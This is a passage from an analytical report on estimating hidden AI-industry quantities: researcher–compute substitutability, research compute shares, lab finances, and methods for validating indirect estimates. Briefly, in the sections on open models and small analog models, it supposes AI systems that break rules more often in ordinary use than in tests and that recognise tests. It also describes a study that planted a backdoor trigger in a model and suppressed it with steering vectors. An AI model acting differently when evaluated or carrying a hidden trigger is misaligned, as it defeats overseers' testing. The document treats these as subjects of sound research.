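where γ is the weight on computing. Suppose the two weights are equal, a company starts with one unit of each input, and AI then multiplies its researchers by 100 while its chips stay the same. At σ = 2 research effort grows 30-fold. At σ = 0.5 it does not quite double, and no number of extra researchers could do more than double it.

In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ·F^λ. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Whether an explosion is plausible depends mostly on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, and Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research that found this possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed chips put a ceiling on F, and an explosion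 requires φ alone to exceed 1. Progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff, which they consider fairly implausible.

The model assumes that better algorithms increase the number of researchers but not the number of experiments they can run. If the same advances also meant that each experiment needed less compute, a fixed supply of chips would limit research less.

### From cost minimisation to an equation

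No company publishes its research effort, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies buy. The derivation has four steps:

1. A company wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest cost. It pays w for a researcher and r for a unit of computing.
2. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on computing. Otherwise the company could move a dollar from one to the other and get more for the same money.
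3. In the formula for F, one more unit of computing adds γ/(1−γ) × (H/K)^(1/σ) times as much effort as one more researcher. By step 2, this ratio equals r/w.
4. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)).

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line relating computing per researcher to relative prices. If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to computing and companies respond with 100 times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they respond with about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

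Like Rosen's estimates of secret costs, the inference depends on an assumption about behaviour. Step 2 fails if a company cannot buy all the chips it wants at the listed price, as happens in a shortage.

Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which research needs experiments close to the size of the company's best models. If T is the computing power used to train those models, the company can run E = xK/T such experiments, where x is larger if researchers can learn from smaller ones. An experiment costs more as models grow. The same four steps then give

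ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln T + a constant.

In practice, this means estimating the same line while also controlling for training compute.

### Five hidden quantities and their proxies

Companies rarely publish any of the five quantities in these equations, so Whitfill and Wu use a proxy for each.

| Quantity | Proxy | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (H) | all employees | PitchBook, a business database | includes sales and office staff |
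| Researchers' pay (w) | average staff cost, or salary of a mid-level researcher | accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job adverts, pay websites and news reports | assumes salary is always 40 percent of total pay |
| Price of computing (r) | rent of the chips the company probably used, per operation | Epoch AI's price data for each company's cloud provider | the mix of chips is partly a guess |
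| Training compute (T) | total for the models released that year | Epoch AI's model database | repeats the previous year's figure if there was no major release |
| Research computing (K) | one third of T, for every company and year | a report on OpenAI's 2024 spending by The Information, a news site | assumes that the ratio never changes |

Whitfill and Wu call the last proxy the coarsest. In the raw-computing version, though, it can be badly wrong without changing the slope of the fitted line, as long as it is wrong by the same factor over time. If companies really used nine units of research computing for each unit of training compute, every value of K would be 27 times too low, which would only move the whole line down. The factor can differ between companies because Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant.

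### Two answers from the same data

The data consist of 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the full set and then varied the data and methods.

| Data used | σ with raw computing | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 firm-years) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
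| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Price of computing calculated differently (27) | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay (27) | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Researchers and computing are strong substitutes when computing is measured in raw terms, but close to perfect complements when it is measured in frontier experiments. In the second case, the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

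The price trends explain the disagreement. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing could substitute for employees. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

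When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard error of the raw-computing estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.66. The 95 percent intervals for the two estimates still do not overlap, running from about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw computing and from about −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments. Standard errors measure how far chance could move an estimate under a given equation, but they don't help a researcher choose between equations.

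In the raw-computing column, calculating the price of computing differently lowers the estimate of σ to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so the data no longer show whether σ is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu describe their variations as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is true of the frontier-experiment column but not of this one.

### What the one-third rule does to the experiments

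The frontier-experiment estimates are more consistent, but the one-third rule makes them hard to interpret. If K is always T/3, then E = xK/T is always x/3, so every company is assumed to be able to run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The estimate is meant to show how companies trade researchers against experiments, but the number of experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

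The algebra shows what the estimate measures instead. Under the rule, the left-hand side of the equation is

ln(K/H) = ln T − ln 3 − ln H.

Training compute (ln T) appears on both sides of the regression, so the regression can match that part exactly, leaving only headcount to explain. A σ of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, staff numbers were 0.10 percent higher when relative pay was 1 percent higher. The shared term also makes the R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for raw computing, less impressive than it looks.

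The result also conflicts with the headcounts. If σ were zero, a company would need a fixed number of researchers for each frontier experiment, so with a fixed number of experiments its headcount would never change. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Whitfill and Wu's own data, staff grew two- to threefold a year at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. So either σ is not zero, the one-third rule is wrong, or something else the model holds constant has changed, such as x or the share of researchers among the staff.

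The raw-computing estimate is less sensitive to the rule. If relative pay rose tenfold over the period while the true ratio of research to training computing rose ninefold, the estimate would be 0.95 too low and the true σ would be about 3.5. If the ratio instead fell ninefold, the true σ would be about 1.6. For σ to be 1, the ratio would have to fall 38-fold for each tenfold rise in relative pay. The calculation of computing prices is a more serious weakness of this estimate.

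### How companies split their research computing

Other evidence suggests that the one-third rule is far from accurate. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split for 2024 from press reports of OpenAI's total computing costs and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. It counted only the final training runs that produced the released versions, not trial runs.

Denain and Wu did the same for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research and development (R&D) computing costs when they listed their shares. They estimated the cost of each final training run from its number of operations, using assumed chip rental prices and utilisation. They then compared the total with R&D computing spending from a period one quarter earlier, because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. Such filings can also be used to check outside estimates.

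| Company | R&D spending on computing | Share for final training runs | Other R&D spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The one-third rule would put $0.33 in every row of the last column. For OpenAI, which spent roughly $500 million on final runs, the rule gives an estimate of about $170 million for other R&D computing, which in fact cost about $4.5 billion.

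Much of the gap seems to come from what "training" includes. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing "to train models" and $1 billion on "research compute amortization", the year's share of a longer-term cost. Dividing the $1 billion by the $3 billion gives one third. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) interprets the $3 billion as covering experiments as well as final runs. It also assumes that the $1 billion is half of a $2 billion cost, which brings the total to $5 billion. Whitfill and Wu applied a ratio based on all training to the compute of released models, which comes mostly from final runs.

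The figures in the table are also uncertain. They measure spending, and chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the ratio of experiments to final runs would be lower if measured in computing operations. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated final-run spending, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

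The ratio differs by a factor of almost three across the three companies. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can copy the leaders' discoveries and so need fewer experiments, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. For estimating σ, it matters more whether the ratio changes over time, and at OpenAI it probably rose after 2024. Epoch AI's 2025 article put R&D computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, but it is doubtful that a ratio that can change this much in a year would stay constant for a decade.

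### Who uses the chips

Total computing capacity is easier to estimate than its uses. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published figures for five developers, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. The accompanying Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains each estimate. The one for OpenAI takes four steps:

1. Start with the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.
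2. Allow for rounding, for errors in OpenAI's figure, and for a 10 percent chance that it includes cooling and other building loads. The central estimate becomes 1.95 gigawatts.
3. Assume that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation.
4. Divide by the power each type of chip needs, and convert the result into H100s.

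The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. Including supporting equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, while a newer GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. The same 1.95 gigawatts would power the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s if all the chips were H100s and 2.4 million if all were GB200s.

| Developer | Estimate, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
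|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | a power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | known data centres and company statements |

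Epoch AI checked the OpenAI estimate using spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100s at the prices of the time, which is close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000. Because the methods rely on different disclosures, their agreement for 2025 is better evidence than a second calculation from the same power figure would be.

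The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor.

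The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind used about 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall, with a range from 32 to 67 percent. Epoch AI acknowledges "significant guesswork" here in its documentation.

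A governance model that uses research computing as an input also requires an estimate of how much capacity serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between R&D and customers, leaving the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s for R&D. This is close to Gan's assumption that companies devote 50 percent of their computing to research, but the estimate covers one company in one year and includes final training runs. For DeepMind, the nearest public figure is the $16.8 billion that its parent, Alphabet, spent in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes legal, staffing and philanthropic costs.

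These figures are a better guide to research computing than one third of training compute, but they go back only to the end of 2023, so they cannot replace that estimate in Whitfill and Wu's regression.

### What makes a proxy usable

A proxy that is wrong by a constant factor can still give the right slope, but one that barely varies, or varies only together with the other variables, cannot. Computing became cheaper in the same years that models grew, investment rose and companies hired. With 27 firm-years, the regression can hardly separate the effect of prices from the effects of those other trends.

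Whitfill and Wu tried to isolate changes in pay by using local wages for skilled workers, which should affect what an AI company pays but not how its research works. Economists use an F-statistic to measure how strongly such a variable affects the price, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. The F-statistic was 125 with raw computing and 9.9 with frontier experiments, because little independent change in relative prices is left once training compute is held constant. Local wages may also depend on the AI companies themselves, whose hiring could push wages up in a city such as San Francisco.

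Random errors in a proxy also distort the estimate, in a predictable direction for a simple regression. For example, the true σ might be 2 in four firm-years, with each recorded relative price 1 too high or too low.

| Firm-year | True ln(w/r) | Recorded ln(w/r) | ln(K/H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The true prices rise by 2 while ln(K/H) rises by 4, which gives the correct slope of 2. The errors spread the recorded prices over a range of 4, and the best-fitting line through the recorded points has a slope of only 1. In general,

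estimated slope = true slope × V/(V + U),

where V is the variance of the true values and U the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so the estimate is half the true value. More data would not help, because the same kind of error would affect every new observation.

In the raw-computing version, random errors in prices would therefore mean that the true σ is higher than 2.58, which strengthens the conclusion that the inputs are substitutes. In the frontier-experiment version, they could mean that the true σ is above 1 even though the estimate is below 1. Suppose the errors have a tenth of the variance of the true prices. Without a control for training compute, they lower the estimate by only 9 percent. If training compute accounts for 90 percent of the variation in true prices, controlling for it leaves a tenth of that variation but all of the error, so the estimate is half the true value.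 The top of the 95 percent interval, about 0.7, would then correspond to a true σ of about 1.4.

These calculations assume that errors in the proxy are unrelated to the outcome, but one of Whitfill and Wu's sources breaks that assumption. For DeepMind and the early years of OpenAI, they calculate average pay by dividing total staff costs by headcount. If the headcount is too high, both pay and computing per researcher come out too low by the same proportion. Errors of this kind pull the estimated slope towards 1, whether the true slope is above or below it. In the example above, they would give an estimate of 1.5, where unrelated errors give 1. DeepMind's accounts are among the most reliable pay data in the study, but dividing by an uncertain headcount introduces this error.

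Changes in the mix of staff could also bias the estimate of σ. If researchers fell from 80 to 40 percent of employees while relative pay rose tenfold, the estimate would be 0.3 too low.

### Later work that depends on the elasticity

Despite these problems, later models of AI progress have needed a value for σ or an assumption in its place. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave out labour and assume that computing used for experiments is a good enough measure of research effort. They justify this by saying that computing is plausibly the main bottleneck and that the assumption simplifies the model.

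Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites Whitfill and Wu for estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, that range from perfect complements to substitutes. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, and varies it from 0 to 0.83, which excludes the raw-computing result of 2.58. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires two returns to exceed 1. The first measures how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given task and has a baseline value of 1.07. The second measures how fast AI takes over research tasks and has a baseline value of 3.45. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations, a figure that Tadepalli says is not a probability.

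The uncertainty about σ matters little there because σ affects only the return on taking over tasks, which would still be about 1.35 at σ = 0 with the other inputs at baseline. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45 percent. Tadepalli concludes that a government that wants to slow AI progress could focus on efficiency, and that at the baseline, cutting the return on efficiency by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion.

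But σ in that model describes how well AI labour replaces human labour across research tasks. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experimental computing, so it doesn't include the substitution between researchers and experiments that Whitfill and Wu studied. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, an explosion might not happen even when both conditions hold, and the 49 percent would be too high.

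Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Instead of estimating σ, they estimate how strong the feedback is now. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research effort by more than 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. Those figures imply a rise in research effort of about 9 percent per point, and the staff probably overestimated their productivity gain.

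The 15 percent threshold also depends on outside estimates. It assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and the inputs figure comes partly from Whitfill and Wu's headcounts. If inputs doubled each year instead, the threshold would be about 10 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and inputs still tripling, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

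The calculation also describes only the present. As AI does more of the research, σ determines how soon a shortage of experiments weakens the feedback. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Outsiders need a company's help to run any of these studies, although Anthropic has let the independent evaluator METR examine internal data on how much AI speeds up its research.

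## Trying an indirect method where the true answer is known

Nobody can check Whitfill and Wu's estimates against the true σ, because no company has published it. But an outsider can try an indirect method in a case where someone did record the hidden quantity. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a case in which the hidden quantity is on record.
2. Run the method using only the data that an outsider would have had.
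3. Compare the result with the record and measure the error.
4. Use the method where no record exists, and assume that the error there will be similar.

The last step is the transfer assumption. A small error in step 3 makes this assumption more plausible but cannot prove it, because the cases with records may differ from those without.

### American sugar refining, 1890 to 1914

Economists had been inferring companies' market power and secret costs from prices for about two decades before Genesove and Mullin (1998) compared such estimates with direct records in *Testing static oligopoly models*. They studied cane sugar refineries on the American East Coast, which all used the same simple process. A refiner needed 1.075 pounds of raw sugar for each pound of refined sugar, and a trade journal printed the prices of both every week.

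The only other marginal costs were for labour, fuel, containers and the like. Genesove and Mullin estimated these from refiners' testimony to a federal commission in 1899, congressional hearings in 1911 and 1912, and government audits of the refiners' books for 1914. The estimates were fairly consistent, at about 26 cents per 100 pounds in 1898 dollars, with a low estimate of 16 cents. At average prices, refined sugar sold for $4.03 per 100 pounds and cost $3.81 to make.

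With these costs and an estimate of demand, they calculated the conduct parameter θ (0 for perfect competition, 1 for monopoly). It averaged 0.10, the value for ten equal firms in the Cournot model. That is low for an industry in which the American Sugar Refining Company had an average market share of 63 percent. They suggest that the threat of new refineries and foreign imports held prices down.

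They then set the cost records aside and estimated θ as an outsider would:

1. Estimate demand separately for the summer quarter, when people bought sugar to can fruit, and for the rest of the year. Imports from Cuba, which depended mostly on harvests and war, served to isolate price changes that American demand had not caused. The price elasticity of demand was about 2.2 for most of the year and 1.0 in summer.
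2. Calculate how much a monopolist would raise the price in summer, when customers were less sensitive to it. With a straight-line demand curve, the answer is $1.05 per 100 pounds. Perfectly competitive firms would not raise it at all.
3. Measure the actual summer rise at a given price of raw sugar, which was 8 cents.
4. Solve for θ. In this model the summer rise equals $2.09 × θ/(1 + θ), so a rise of 8 cents gives a θ of 0.04.

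Once θ is known, the part of the price that is not profit must be cost.

| | Inferred, recipe unknown | Inferred, recipe known | Direct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct parameter θ | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| Raw sugar per pound of refined sugar | 1.052 pounds | 1.075 pounds (given) | 1.075 pounds |
| Other costs per 100 pounds | 47 cents | 39 cents | 26 cents |

Genesove and Mullin conclude that the method performed reasonably well, and for some questions it did. A regulator using it would have correctly concluded that prices were far below the monopoly level. It also tracked changes well. The inferred θ fell by 0.11 during the industry's two price wars, compared with 0.13 in the direct records.

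The method was less accurate on the secret quantities. The inferred total cost was only 3 percent too high, but most of that total was raw sugar, whose price was public. The inferred refining cost was 50 to 80 percent too high, and the inferred profit margin was 9 cents per 100 pounds when the true margin was 22 cents. An outsider using the method could not have ruled out perfect competition, although the direct records do.

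The error came mainly from the method's assumption that firms' conduct does not vary with the season. Under that assumption, a small summer price rise must mean little market power. But the refiners competed hardest in summer. Some theories of collusion predict this, because firms have less to lose from a price war when demand is about to fall. The economist Kenneth Corts had argued that the method fails for this reason whenever firms think ahead, and more data would not help.

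Assuming the wrong kind of conduct gave much worse results than estimating conduct. With monopoly assumed, the best-fitting estimate was 0.53 pounds of raw sugar per pound of refined sugar, which is physically impossible. An outsider who knew some chemistry could have rejected that model without seeing any company's accounts.

Genesove and Mullin also tested the models on a natural experiment they had left out of the estimation. In the summer of 1897, during the Cuban Revolution, imports from Cuba stopped. Raw sugar cost 68 cents more than a year earlier, and refined sugar cost 70 cents more. The monopoly model predicted a rise of 18 cents, and the perfect competition model predicted 69. Yet with the recipe unknown, the competition model had estimated refining costs at 67 cents, more than twice the true figure. A model can therefore forecast prices accurately and still be badly wrong about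 a hidden cost.

They point out that the sugar industry was also an unusually favourable case, because the product was uniform and the largest cost was public and varied a great deal. They argue that a failure there would have cast serious doubt on the method, so its success is weaker evidence for using it elsewhere. Market power was low throughout, and Corts expected the method to do worst when market power is high. The AI industry has no fixed recipe. The amount of computing behind each answer is secret and changes with every new model.

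### Open models as stand-ins

In AI, open-weight models can serve the same purpose as the sugar records, since anyone can look up their size and examine their internal activity. Li and Nikolić fitted their estimates of model size to open models, and Goyal and colleagues trained their lie detectors on them.

Suppose ten open models break a rule two to five times as often in ordinary use as in tests, and three times as often on average. A closed system breaks the rule once per 1,000 test queries. Under the transfer assumption, a researcher would predict three violations per 1,000 queries in ordinary use, with a range of two to five. That range covers the variation among the ten open models, but not the possibility that the closed system's ratio lies outside it.

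Open models are not far behind closed ones in ability. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

But models with similar scores may have been trained with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, a score of 148, and the closed Grok 4, released six months earlier, a score of 147. It estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but the estimates for other recent open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, are also between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a researcher fitted a relation between training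 compute and behaviour to these open models, the leading closed systems would therefore be outside the range of the data.

Besides scale, two other differences can break the transfer assumption:

- **Distillation.** Developers often train a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The small model may then score higher than its own size and training compute would suggest, and it may copy the larger model's manner of answering without copying whatever produces it.
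- **Product layers.** A closed product includes hidden instructions and filters that a downloaded model lacks. In the rule-breaking example, a good filter could make the closed system's violations in use rarer than predicted. If the system were better than open models at recognising tests, they would be more common.

A researcher can test part of the transfer assumption by fitting the relation to small or old models and predicting the largest and newest. This is a harder test than leaving out one model at a time, because most omitted models are similar in size to others still in the data. But it tests extrapolation only among open models. Li's method predicted most open models' sizes well, but its estimates for GPT-5.5 varied several-fold depending on the scoring rule.

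Researchers can also calculate how wrong the transfer assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. If a law allowed 10 violations per 1,000 queries, the closed system in the example would exceed the limit only if it broke the rule more than ten times as often in use as in tests, which is over twice the highest ratio among the open models. If the law allowed four per 1,000, a ratio within the range observed among the open models could put the system over the limit, so their results would not establish whether it complied.

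### Small models that companies would have to publish

One way to make the stand-ins more similar to closed systems is to have the same company build both. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier AI model to release a small open "analog" within one to three months. The company would distil the analog from the large model, using the same training data, a similar design and 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights. The paper estimates the computing cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model.

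An analog could help outsiders calibrate their methods. Li's size estimates, for example, are too low for companies whose models often decline to answer. If a company's analog declined as often as its large model, outsiders could see how much declining lowered the score at a known size. The analog would also put bounds on the size of the large model. If the analog had 8 billion weights, the large model would have between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion. Upadhyay and colleagues chose a wide range to let companies keep the exact size secret.

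The case for analogs depends on evidence that findings about small models carry over to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with half a billion weights. They found a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, that suppressed the behaviour. Adapted versions of the vector cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 percent to under 5 percent in models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. In another experiment, steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion.

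The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The experiments also show that a remedy transfers, but they don't show whether the two models misbehave equally often. The researchers needed access to the internals of both models to adapt a vector. An outsider with only the analog could design a remedy but could not check whether it worked in the closed system.

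Upadhyay and colleagues discuss several objections themselves:

- An analog might reveal trade secrets or help people misuse the large model. They answer with the size limit, the delay and a security review before release.
- Customers might use the analog instead of the paid product. They expect the size limit to make it too weak for that.
- Some behaviours might appear only in the largest models. They accept that research on transfer is at an early stage, and call for continued testing and regular reviews of the policy.

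The last objection is the most serious for testing governance models with analogs. Many of these models concern the dangers of the most capable systems, and an analog with at most 5 percent as many weights as the product may not be capable enough to show those dangers. A company could also train the analog more carefully than the product, knowing that outsiders would study it.

### Checking estimates against a securities filing

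Sometimes a company later publishes the figures that outsiders have been trying to estimate. Anthropic released its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, in October 2026 and added third-quarter accounts in November. Outsiders had been circulating estimates of its finances for a year, and some of them covered the same periods and items as the accounts.

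Two of the earlier figures were Anthropic's own projections, reported in the press. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) gave its projected revenue for 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave its projected operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI compiled costs for 2025 from second-hand reports of Anthropic's finances. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) repeated a report that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) cited press reports of third-quarter revenue.

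The accounts for 2025 come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), based on a draft that Reuters saw in September. The accounts for the first half of 2026 come from FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The third-quarter accounts come from the research company Sacra.

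| Item | Earlier figure | Source | Anthropic's accounts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.7 billion | The Decoder | $4.6 billion | +2% |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Epoch AI | $4.6 billion | −2% |
| Computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion | Epoch AI | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| All operating costs, 2025 | $9.7 billion | Epoch AI | $12.65 billion | −23% |
| Computing, first quarter of 2026 | $3 billion | Epoch AI | $3.4 billion | −10% |
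| Computing, second quarter of 2026 | $6 billion | Epoch AI | $5.6 billion | +7% |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $0.56 billion | The Next Web | $0.97 billion | −43% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Understanding AI | $17.0 billion | −1% |

The revenue figures were almost exact, and the computing figures were within about 10 percent. The errors were larger for quantities that depend on the difference between two others. Operating profit is a small difference between large revenues and large costs, so modest errors in either can make it badly wrong. Growth in computing costs had the same problem. The reported figure for the first quarter was too low and the one for the second was too high, so spending appeared to double when it actually rose by about two thirds. A governance model that uses a company's growth rate would have had a much less accurate input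 than one that uses its level of spending.

These results mainly show that the leaks were accurate, because most of the earlier figures came indirectly from Anthropic's own books. They are weaker evidence about methods that infer costs from outside. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used computing data to estimate Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) at about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, so serving customers would have cost about $6.5 billion. Anthropic's accounts put that cost at $2.4 billion for the entire half-year, so the quarter's margin was at least 79 percent by the accounts' definition. PitchBook may have defined the margin differently, or may have counted much of the computing that Anthropic used for research as a cost of serving customers.

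Conversely, an estimate can match a company's accounts without measuring the same thing. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses hardware costs and guessed model sizes to calculate that Anthropic earns a gross margin of 83 to 89 percent at its list prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had 85 percent of its revenue left after serving costs in the first half of 2026. But that revenue includes $3.2 billion from subscriptions, which customers do not buy at the list price per token. The match also does not confirm the post's guesses about model size, because errors in size and in the cost of running the chips could cancel out.

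A profit margin can depend more on which costs it includes than on how accurate the inputs are. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and a gross margin of 33 percent. This implies that it spent $8.8 billion on answering users' requests, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. Leaving out the cost of serving free users would raise the margin to about 66 percent. A researcher who wants to check an estimate against a later filing should therefore write down in advance which costs the estimate includes.

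Someone may be able to check an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues in this way. They estimated that OpenAI's gross margin was about 30 percent during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, with a 90 percent interval from 25 to 45 percent. They revised their figures in March 2026 after receiving new information about costs. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, so its accounts for that period are still private.

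The accounting categories in a filing may not match the quantities in a governance model. Anthropic's three main cost categories are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. According to Tom's Hardware, the company treats its computing as a single shared resource and does not explain how it is divided between training, research and serving customers. Outsiders can calculate only that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of computing costs in the first half of 2026. They therefore cannot tell from the filing whether Gan's assumed research share of 50 percent is too low.

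The companies that file are also unrepresentative. Investors and reporters had been following Anthropic closely, and its figures had leaked repeatedly. Google DeepMind's costs are included in Alphabet's accounts, and fewer leaks are available for estimating them. The 7 percent error for Anthropic's computing in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the error in an estimate for DeepMind.

### Worlds with a planted answer

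A researcher who cannot find a real case with a known answer can simulate one. The researcher writes a computer model of the world, chooses the value of the hidden quantity, generates the data an outsider would see, and applies the method to those data alone. Any difference between the estimate and the chosen value is then an error of the method.

Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) used this technique in *Beyond Provenance* on a policy question about personalised AI memory, the information about a person's preferences that an AI service builds up over many conversations. Copying a memory for a new use is almost free, but keeping it accurate takes continued input from the person and engineering work from the company. Each use also exposes the person to some risk. Under their theory, the person should be paid more than enough to cover that risk when the person's productivity in keeping the memory accurate,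 divided by the company's, is above a certain threshold.

A regulator would have to estimate this ratio, and the obvious way is to measure how much the memory improves when either side makes more effort. Chen and colleagues tried this in a simulated economy where they had set the ratio themselves.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ratio | 0.93 | 2.78 | 9.26 |
| Estimated ratio | 0.24 | 0.73 | 2.44 |

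The estimate was too low by a factor of about 3.8 every time. Each extra unit of effort improves an accurate memory less than a poor one, so the regression understated how productive the person was. When the simulated memories were almost perfect, the estimate of the person's effect on accuracy fell by a factor of 48.

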